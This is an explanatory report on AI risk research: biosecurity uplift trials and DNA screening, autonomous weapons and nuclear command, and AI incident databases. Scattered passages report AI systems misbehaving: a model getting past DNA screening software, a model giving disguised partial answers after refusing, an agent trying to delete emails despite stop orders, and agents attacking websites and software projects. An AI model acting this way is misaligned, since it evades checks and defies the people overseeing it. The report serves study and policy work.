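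AI helped least with assembling DNA. Participants with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because models often gave the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

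Before the results were out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts for the three central tasks:

| | Success with internet only (%) | Success with AI as well (%) |
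|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30 | 40 |
| Superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| All forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, though 17 virologists is a small sample. The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's result. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

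### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from AI. The results are still evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, which many people had feared.

Participants in the trial also had some advantages over an attacker, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials in secret. Other conditions may have held them back. They could not study at home, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, so they never used the skill that the Virology Capabilities Test measures. Someone determined to succeed might learn to use a model better than a paid volunteer.

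The trial's biggest limitation is now its age. Participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived two weeks before the trial ended. Incorrect DNA sequences held participants back in 2025, but they are less of an obstacle now that agents can design DNA fragments as well as experts. Better models help less with unsteady hands or contaminated cultures. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

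In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the trial notes that a company usually has a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas this trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author therefore proposes trials about every six months, on several models at once, to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. The trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, but cost is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such trials. This schedule would suit models that stay on a company's servers, where the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial turns out badly, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The US government's testing centre has also drafted guidance on uplift studies.

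METR also points out that the trial covered only one route to harm, in which AI helps a novice do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. AI might instead help a team of trained biologists do something new. That is harder to study because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define and the research itself could be dangerous.

### How high scores and a null result fit together

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on SecureBio's test, but novices who could use o3 did no better on the main outcome than novices who could not. Both results can be right because the test leaves out much of what a novice has to do. In the test, a virologist has already noticed the problem, photographed it and described it in the correct terms. A novice has to do all of that, then judge whether the model's answer makes sense and carry it out. The novice can fail at any of these steps, even if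 the model knows the answer.

People who are more worried stress how quickly models' knowledge is improving and who might use it. Brent and McKelvey judged in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They based this on examples of what models will explain, which is weaker evidence than a trial of whether anyone succeeds with the explanation. SecureBio's biologists questioned GPT-5.6 Sol at length and found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human judgement.

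People who are less worried infer that knowledge was never the main obstacle. The trial supports this view for novices, at least for mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked and can tell when a model is wrong. Trained biologists are also far more likely to succeed without AI, so even modest help to a few of them could matter more than a large improvement among novices who would still fail.

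### Screening orders for DNA

SecureBio wants several barriers, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Some of them do not depend on what AI models know. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can screen each order before filling it. Software compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose. SecureBio argues that such screening, together with limits on sharing the genomes of dangerous pathogens, allows more time to build better defences.

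Screening works only if companies agree on which sequences are dangerous. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium tries to settle this, according to a page on the funding site Manifund. It has more than 30 member organisations, including an association of DNA manufacturers and all the major providers of screening software.

AI could weaken this barrier. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, and in most attempts it found a known way past one commercial screening program. The method would be inconvenient for a real attacker, and the version with safeguards refused the task. Even so, maintainers of screening software now have to test it against AI as well as people.

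### Filtering training data and restricting answers

Another approach is to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the model. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of their training data, and that the companies used them for several frontier models. Unlike the unlearning that the Center for AI Safety tested with WMDP, filtering means that the model never learns the material, which makes it especially attractive for open-weight models. But an agent with web access can still look up the material, and someone with the weights can train the model on the missing papers.

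AI safeguards have to stop dangerous requests without blocking medical researchers. *BioTIER* (2026), a SecureBio benchmark, tests this with 542 prompts that experts have sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of them, but it answered 99% of the safe ones.

Counting refusals can also make a model look safer than it is. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, the model sometimes declined a task and then offered an "alternative" that contained part of the answer.

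SecureBio suggests that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while legitimate researchers keep their access. OpenAI already does something similar. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that only approved scientists, research institutions and government partners can use. OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

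None of this works well once a company releases a model's weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds, but users can train that behaviour away.

### Detecting outbreaks early

If every other barrier fails, early warning can still limit the damage. Most monitoring tests for known pathogens, so it could miss an engineered one. SecureBio's detection team instead sequences all the genetic material in samples of wastewater and nasal swabs. Software then checks for signs of genetic engineering or other anomalies, and an AI system sorts through the alerts before human experts review them.

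The process takes about 14 days from sample to result, and a fast-moving outbreak could spread a long way in that time. SecureBio has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut this to three days within a year and extend the swab programme to three more cities. Most of the improvement should come from faster transport and automated laboratory work rather than new science. Protecting a whole country would cost much more, and a warning is useful only if health authorities act on it. But this defence works the same way against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks, regardless of whether an attacker used AI or which model they used.

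### Who pays for SecureBio

SecureBio's largest long-standing funder is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it listed four grants to SecureBio totalling about $9.4 million, and Mueller and Donoughe mention a further multi-year grant to the AI team. They also list grants from the Frontier Model Forum, licence fees from AI companies that use SecureBio's tests, a contract with the US government's AI testing centre and a share in another with the European Union's AI Office.

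SecureBio therefore takes money from the industry whose models it assesses. It says the OpenAI Foundation's grant can fund only detection work and doesn't limit what anyone at SecureBio may publish, and that the AI team has its own leadership and budget. During the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. It also published the 66% refusal rate, which was unflattering to OpenAI. These safeguards address the influence of the grant better than the AI team's dependence on AI companies, since the team earns fees from them and needs their permission to test a model before its release.

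## SIPRI and the use of AI in war

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has studied conflict, weapons and arms control since 1966. It works from open sources and is best known for its figures on military spending and the arms trade. It also has a programme on AI governance.

SIPRI focuses more on what governments will do with AI and how their rivals will react than SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which mostly study what a model can do. A test might show how often targeting software misidentifies a lorry, but not whether a commander may lawfully use that software in a town, or whether the country under attack would take a mistaken strike for the start of a war. SIPRI therefore relies more on law, history and interviews than on experiments, and many of its remedies work only if governments agree to them.

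### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon, in the UN definition that JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. People still make decisions, but they make them earlier. An attack might go like this:

1. A commander decides what the weapon may attack, such as armoured vehicles, and sets an area and a time limit.
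2. An operator launches it.
3. Software compares what the weapon's sensors pick up with the description of the target.
4. If the match is close enough, the weapon strikes. Nobody has approved that particular strike, and the operator may not know in advance where it will happen.

The commander's decision can be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. A bus may have driven into the area, or a tank crew may have climbed out to surrender. A person watching through a camera might notice, but software will respond correctly only if its developers prepared it for such a case. If a thousand drones run the same software, they may all make the same mistake before anyone can correct it.

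Some warships have had automatic defences for decades, because people are too slow to shoot down an incoming missile. Missiles over open sea are much easier to identify than soldiers in a village. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have already used drones that can strike independently in a few conflict zones, but not yet widely.

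### AI that recommends targets

In other systems, AI only recommends targets. The software combines data such as drone footage and intercepted calls to produce a list, and an officer reviews each target and decides whether to attack. This keeps a person in charge, at least formally, but the officer may trust the software too much, which psychologists call automation bias.

Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If officers catch 80 of the mistakes, 20 wrongful strikes go ahead. If the officers are rushed and catch only 20, 80 do. Even when officers are careful, software that produces ten times as many targets will lead to ten times as many wrongful strikes if the error rate and the quality of checking stay the same.

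People trusted automated systems too much even before modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A human decision was part of the process, but it did not prevent the mistake.

An officer needs time, access to the underlying evidence and the freedom to reject a recommendation without being blamed for it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officers have these, because armies rarely publish how often their staff overrule the software. The AI Now Institute has criticized the use of commercial language models in some of the newer tools.

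### AI and nuclear command

AI could affect a decision to use nuclear weapons even if no government lets it launch them. Satellites and radar collect signs of an attack, software sorts the signals, and officers brief a leader. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so the leader may have only a few minutes to decide. AI could give the leader more time to think by sorting the signals faster, but the leader could have less time if rivals used AI to attack faster or if commanders came to expect an answer as quickly as the software produced its warning.

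In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A more sophisticated system might have made fewer such errors, but officers might then have been less willing to doubt it.

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that scientists from the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, covers nuclear risk alongside biological, cyber and military risk in *Converging Risks* (2026). It uses a formula common in national security:

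Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might cause harm and what they are able to do. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let the harm happen, including poor cooperation between people and machines. Consequence is the damage. The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI may affect all three at once. It can strengthen attackers, make systems harder to understand and shorten the time for a response. Since the formula multiplies the three terms, a 20% increase in each would raise the total by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Nobody can measure these quantities for nuclear war, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

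For military decision support and systems close to nuclear command, the Federation recommends stricter approval for riskier uses, independent review, audit logs and human-factors testing. Testers could, for example, give duty officers a warning tool that is sometimes wrong and measure how often they notice. Human-factors testing is probably the most valuable of the four measures because it examines the officers and the software together. Audit logs would be little use after a nuclear war, but they would help investigators learn from exercises and near misses.

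The Future of Life Institute paid for the report and helped run the meetings behind it, which more than 300 people attended. Its founder, Max Tegmark, has publicly criticised governments for continuing to talk about autonomous weapons while armies use them. The Federation says the views in the report are its own. It looks for policies that would make sense whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something much harder to control, rather than relying on one forecast of AI progress.

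### How civilian AI can threaten peace

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) examines AI products that companies and universities make for non-military purposes, whereas diplomats have mostly discussed AI made for armies. Boulanin and Palayer work at SIPRI, and Ovink works at the UN's disarmament office. The European Union funded the project, and more than 200 experts contributed to it.

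Boulanin and colleagues use Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories of misuse, accident and structural risk. Their clearest example of misuse is the commercial drone. Manufacturers add features, useful to farmers and photographers, that let a drone navigate by itself and follow a person. Armies and armed groups have used the same features in war. DJI, the largest manufacturer, says it opposes any use of its products as weapons, but its drones have been used on a massive scale in Ukraine.

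The accidents they have in mind are less direct. In their scenario, chatbots fill the internet with errors, and people stop trusting what they read, including what their government tells them. Then a cyberattack paralyses part of the economy. Before the government knows who was responsible, the public blames a particular country and demands retaliation, and officials struggle to calm them. Each step is plausible, but the scenario requires several of them to happen in turn. Boulanin and colleagues also put loss of control in this category, and note that many AI experts find it highly implausible.

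Boulanin and colleagues include a dilemma about open-weight models among their structural risks. Publishing an advanced model helps weaker armies catch up and makes it easier for anyone to turn a commercial drone into a weapon. Restricting access creates resentment among countries that go without. After the United States limited exports of AI chips to China, for example, China promoted a UN resolution criticising such controls. Boulanin and colleagues think both options have drawbacks and do not choose between them.

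They also asked a small group of experts from government, universities, companies and civil society to rate their worry about misuse from 0 to 5. The experts then said whether generative AI was "game-changing", meaning it introduced new threats.

| Area | Gave the highest level of concern | Called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 9 of 15 | 9 of 14 |
| Political uses, such as deception and surveillance | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
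| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3 of 11 |

Physical attacks worried them least, though nine of the 14 chose 4 out of 5. The group was too small to represent experts in general. Boulanin and colleagues also warn of "familiarity bias", in which AI researchers tend to stress what is new about a model, while specialists in a field such as biosecurity tend to compare it with older technologies and worry less.

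### What SIPRI asks of developers

In their 2025 report, Boulanin and colleagues mainly recommend responsible innovation, which means looking for possible harms during research and design and changing the product before release. They ask large AI companies to publish how they assess risks and how far they rely on outside experts, and to let approved outsiders test models with the safety restrictions off. Small companies told them that the risk of military or criminal use of their products was rarely a top priority. These companies could start with free checklists or outside help. Universities could teach responsible innovation in technical classes and consider it in promotions.

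Boulanin and colleagues believe that these practices could prevent or reduce most of the risks they describe. Their drone example gives reason to doubt this, because DJI's opposition did not keep its products out of the war. Responsible innovation works better when a company keeps control of its product, for example by running a model on its own servers. It also depends on the company wanting to avoid military use, and OpenAI, Google and Meta are no longer reluctant to take military contracts.

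Boulanin and colleagues accept that companies will not do enough by themselves, since a careful firm bears costs that its competitors avoid. They ask governments to develop facilities for independent testing and to give companies, especially small ones, resources on responsible innovation. Governments could also agree on common testing methods through bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

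### Legal reviews, limits and agreements between states

The oldest safeguard for weapons themselves is a legal review. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Reviewers can examine a rifle once, but they would have to repeat any serious review of software, because an update or new training data may change which targets it selects. Each state also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, which gives its rivals little reassurance.

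Another approach is to limit which autonomous weapons armies may have and how they may use them. In 2020 SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed rules on the weapon itself, such as what it can target and how long it can operate, on where armies can use it, and on how people supervise it. Under such rules, a system that shoots down missiles around a warship could remain legal, while a drone that targets people in a city might not.

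States can also try to make mistakes less dangerous through confidence-building measures. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships from provoking each other at sea. Similar arrangements for AI might include notice of tests and a hotline for reporting that a strike was a malfunction. The other side might not believe such a report, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also blame its software.

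In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful, but it does not cover the software those humans would use to tell whether an attack is under way.

### The case against a ban

The main military argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons can work in situations where other weapons can't. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, but a drone that finds its own target doesn't need a link. Autonomous defences can also react to a large attack faster than people can. A country that gave up such weapons would be at a disadvantage against one that kept them. Supporters of a treaty can answer part of this argument by allowing autonomous defences against missiles and drones, but that would not help an army whose attack drones are being jammed.

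Opponents also argue that machines could be more precise. Software does not get tired, frightened or angry, and it might hold fire when a nervous soldier would shoot. This could well be true for some targets, such as tanks in open country, but an accurate weapon can still kill a civilian it has mistaken for a fighter. An army could also get some of the benefit by using the software to warn a human operator or block a strike, without letting it start one.

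Verification is the hardest problem for supporters of a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. A treaty could require weapons to keep records of human commands, which investigators might examine after a suspicious attack, but governments would be reluctant to hand over those records and could alter them.

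Treaties can work without inspections. The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has none, yet armies have not widely adopted them. However, these lasers offered little that other weapons could not do, so armies lost little by giving them up. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that banned such weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to defend than a ban on all autonomous weapons, because armies would give up less and it would cover the cases in which mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

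### The 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026.

Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, before the November review conference in Geneva. He takes the vote as a sign of broad support for international controls. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a legally binding addition to the convention) in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, suggested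 15 days a year for two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference kept the 2028 date but not the commitment to a binding treaty. On 21 November, members told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument over 2027 and 2028. They will decide later whether it should be binding. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, while about 100 countries supported them. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by a campaign group, puts the number of supporters at 98, but JURIST makes the weaker claim that these states either support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one.

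The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons. Its objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Most participating governments replied that the existing law was not written for automated targeting. For example, the law requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and it is unclear how anyone could do that properly hours before a weapon finds its target.

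The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted such rules told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The new mandate gives the experts a text to write and a deadline, but the states that opposed a binding treaty in November can still block one in 2028.

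Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to consider negotiating outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines, which most countries have banned under a separate 1997 treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave it.

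## CSET, the AI Incident Database and the study of accidents

Researchers can study AI accidents by collecting and comparing real cases, while those who study how AI could start a pandemic or a nuclear war rely on experiments and scenarios, because nobody has yet used AI to start one. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in Washington in 2019, advises policymakers on how new technologies affect security. Much of its work on accidents uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did.

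Sean McGregor began building the database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he recalls that aviation and nuclear power had long kept records of their failures, while AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes. The database opened in November 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit McGregor co-founded, now runs it. Anyone can submit a published report, and the editors also look for cases themselves. The database still lacks secure funding. A one-year trial announced in January 2026 offers AI safety and compliance organisations early access to the data and a say in the database's development.

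### Robustness, specification and assurance

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) divides AI failures into three kinds, using a scheme from safety researchers at DeepMind. Its scenarios are fictional, but there are real cases of each kind.

In a robustness failure, an unusual input makes the system malfunction. In 2018, for example, a Chinese facial recognition system for catching jaywalkers flagged a face in a bus advertisement. Such failures are especially likely when conditions differ from the system's training data. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter because it did not detect the glass. Two days later, another company's robot hit a bus shelter in the same city.

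In a specification failure, the system does what its designers told it to do, but their instructions left out something important. Social media companies, for example, built algorithms to recommend engaging posts. Conspiracy theories and hate speech engage many people, so the algorithms promoted them, and the companies had to keep adding fixes. Making such an algorithm better at its task would not help, since it would find the most engaging conspiracy theories even faster.

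In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it is running. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an English test that immigrants to Britain had to pass. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. ETS should have doubted software that flagged nearly every recording, but each reviewer judged one recording at a time. The software may well have had a robustness problem too, and better monitoring would have exposed it.

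Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have a similar problem. In many of the crashes that US road safety investigators examined, the system handed control to the driver less than a second before impact, leaving the driver, who was formally in charge, no time to act.

Arnold and Toner think severe accidents are more likely under competitive pressure, in complex or very fast systems, when users are untrained or distracted, and when many copies of one model are in use.

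An AI system can also do harm while working as intended. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, in 2016. Hoffmann cites an evaluation that found it led to about 70 police dispatches a day over the next six years. Officers took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number and were less likely to make an arrest. She calls this integration harm, because it comes from putting the system into a particular workplace or city. It is one of her six mechanisms of harm:

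- **Unintentional:** AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm.
- **Intentional:** harmful design, misuse and attacks on AI systems.

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89 cases. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm, because the reports had too little information about the system.

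### CSET's test for AI harm

People who count AI accidents first have to decide what to include. CSET's researchers annotated about 100 incidents over a year, and Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, turned that experience into a framework. An AI harm needs four elements:

1. **An entity:** a person, place or thing that experiences the harm.
2. **A harm event or harm issue:** an event is harm that definitely happened, while an issue is harm that did not happen but reasonably could have.
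3. **An AI system:** each organisation that uses the framework has to define this for itself.
4. **A direct link:** the harm would not have happened if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently.

They also separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. A near miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent and only luck or an unusual intervention prevented it. In 2016, for instance, a self-driving Uber ran a red light and nearly hit another car.

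The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is a clear case:

1. The entity is the pedestrian, an identifiable person.
2. Her death is a harm event, and it is tangible.
3. The car used an AI model to recognise what was on the road.
4. The model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so it was late to recognise her. That is the direct link.

The engineers' decision to turn off emergency braking does not change the result, because the AI does not have to be the only cause. The framework therefore identifies where AI contributed to harm, but not how to divide the blame between the software and the company.

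Two other cases fail the test. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI did not cause the crash. In the second case, American hospitals used a formula for kidney function that included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients. The formula is directly linked to the harm, but it is not an AI system under CSET's definition, which excludes simple statistical rules.

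A Scottish football match in October 2020 is harder to classify. The club broadcast the game with an AI camera that was supposed to follow the ball but kept following a referee's bald head. The AI system's mistake plainly spoiled the broadcast, and the referee and the fans were possible victims, but it is unclear whether anyone was harmed. Some people would call it a disappointment, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered distress.

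CSET's version of the framework for the database probably excludes this case. It defines tangible harm as injury, financial loss or physical damage, and nobody seems to have suffered any of these. It tracks only three intangible harms: harmful content, discrimination, and violations of rights or democratic norms. An organisation that also tracked psychological harm could use the same framework and count the match as an AI harm. Hoffmann and Frase accept such differences and ask users to publish their definitions, which makes disagreements easier to trace but doesn't make different organisations' totals comparable.

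In other cases, it is unclear whether the AI is linked to the harm, and the database's guide lets annotators answer "maybe".

### What the database contains

The Uber crash, the Delhi crash, the kidney formula and the football match each have their own entry in the database, but only the Uber crash clearly passes CSET's test, so the number of entries is not a count of AI harms.

The AI Incident Database contained just over 540 incidents in June 2023. By mid-November 2026, its highest incident number was 1828, assigned to a case in which a safety-testing firm's agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website. New entries are arriving faster. The editors added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to that quarter's *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), 108 in the next three months, and 148 from May to July 2026. Annual totals rose from fewer than 100 until 2022 to 362 in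 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Globaia.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries from May to July into ten themes. Many of the entries are based on allegations or a few press reports.

| Theme | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A deepfake of Mark Carney used in a nearly $1 million fraud |
| Political influence | 25 | Fake videos of candidates in Kosovo |
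| Errors in court filings and other formal records | 19 | Citations of court cases that do not exist |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 | A robotaxi swept away after entering a flooded road |
| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 | Fake nude images of school pupils |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | A poster falsely announcing an actor's death |
| Chatbots, self-harm and violence | 11 | A chatbot allegedly reinforcing a user's delusions |
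| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | An agent trying to delete emails despite orders to stop |
| Public bodies and civil rights | 8 | A wrongful arrest after a false facial match |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Secret scoring of job applicants |

The two largest groups are mostly deliberate deception, which is misuse. Accidents are easier to find among the formal records and physical systems, which together make up a quarter of the entries. Hoffmann's random sample, which drew on older incidents, had a larger share of AI failures. The difference could mean misuse is growing, but it could also reflect what the editors were looking for.

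### Why the counts are not rates

To know how risky a technology is, researchers need a rate:

rate of harm = number of harms ÷ number of uses

The database includes only some of the harms from AI and doesn't track how often AI is used. If robotaxi crashes doubled while the number of trips quadrupled, the database would show twice as many crashes even though each trip had become half as risky. Airlines can divide accidents by flights, but nobody has a comparable count of AI uses.

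Press coverage also affects which harms the editors find. In March 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the database were in English. Dramatic stories attract more coverage than, say, a slow decline in the quality of a public service. Editors' interests affect the selection too. Fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search for earlier cases there, and Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

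An entry can also stand for one victim or for thousands. One entry covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, and another covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Duplicates can inflate totals if a database fails to recognise that several articles describe the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects incidents and hazards from news articles and listed about 17,600 in September 2026, nearly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. It says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

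Editors often add incidents to the AI Incident Database long after they happen. Google's earthquake alerts reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023, but the editors didn't add the case until 2026. Totals for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data notes.

Many events never become public. In September 2026, Axios reported tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents at leading companies. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm (Marcus, 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Testers sometimes publish their own failures, as the UK AI Security Institute did after a model attacked a real software project in July 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how many other failures stay private.

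The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a separate Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The AI Incident Database listed only 11 entries under AI agents and cybersecurity in three months. The difference reflects what each project looks for more than how often agents misbehave. The rise in July is worth investigating, but it could be partly due to more people using agents or reporting problems with them.

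For these reasons, the database is poor evidence of whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous, but much better evidence that a particular failure can happen. Engineers need to know about such failures before they build a similar system.

### Aviation as a model for AI reporting

CSET and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience want governments to collect reports of AI incidents systematically instead of depending on the press. Both use aviation as a model. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while pilots can report smaller mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA.

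A pilot describes how this works in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of restricted airspace. The pilot thought the controller had cleared him to enter, and he clipped the edge of it. Nobody was hurt, and without his report there might have been no record of the problem. A collection of such reports can reveal a confusing phrase or procedure before it causes a crash. The published versions need not identify whoever reported the mistake (Carnegie Mellon University slides, 2026).

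CSET's support for mandatory incident reporting has become firmer over time. In 2021, Arnold and Toner suggested that the government consider a repository of accidents and near misses, with compulsory disclosure as one option. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, and having an independent board investigate serious cases. In January 2025, CSET published a standard list of what a mandatory report should contain. By October 2025, Hoffmann was calling mandatory reporting a priority.

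Reports from citizens matter because the people affected may notice a fault first. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and gave wrong results for more than 19% of people in the programme. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to examine the software. Requiring the supplier to report known errors would not have helped, because the supplier did not know about this one.

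In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argues that British regulation lacks an authority that collects and investigates AI incidents, as other safety-critical industries have. He cites more than 10,000 safety incidents in news reports since 2014. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the centre's observatory has since asked AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents.

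### Liability, secrecy and burden

The most serious objection concerns liability, because a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to give that account to the victim's lawyers. McGregor thinks this explains why companies have shared so little with the database. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor proposes that companies' lawyers turn internal incident reports into engineering requirements without adding to legal risk. This could make a company's own products safer, but its competitors would learn nothing from the failure, and victims might find it harder to prove their cases.

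Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets and about the work of reporting. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) therefore recommends a voluntary, confidential system that requires as few answers as possible. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal reporting hub that would let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems. These measures should encourage reporting, but a short form may leave out the technical details that would explain a failure, and companies with the most to hide will report least under a voluntary system. Confidential reports help other developers only if someone publishes the lessons from them.

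*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. A definition that included every wrong answer from a chatbot would give regulators far too many reports to read, while one limited to deaths and disasters would exclude reports of near misses, which are among the most useful in aviation.

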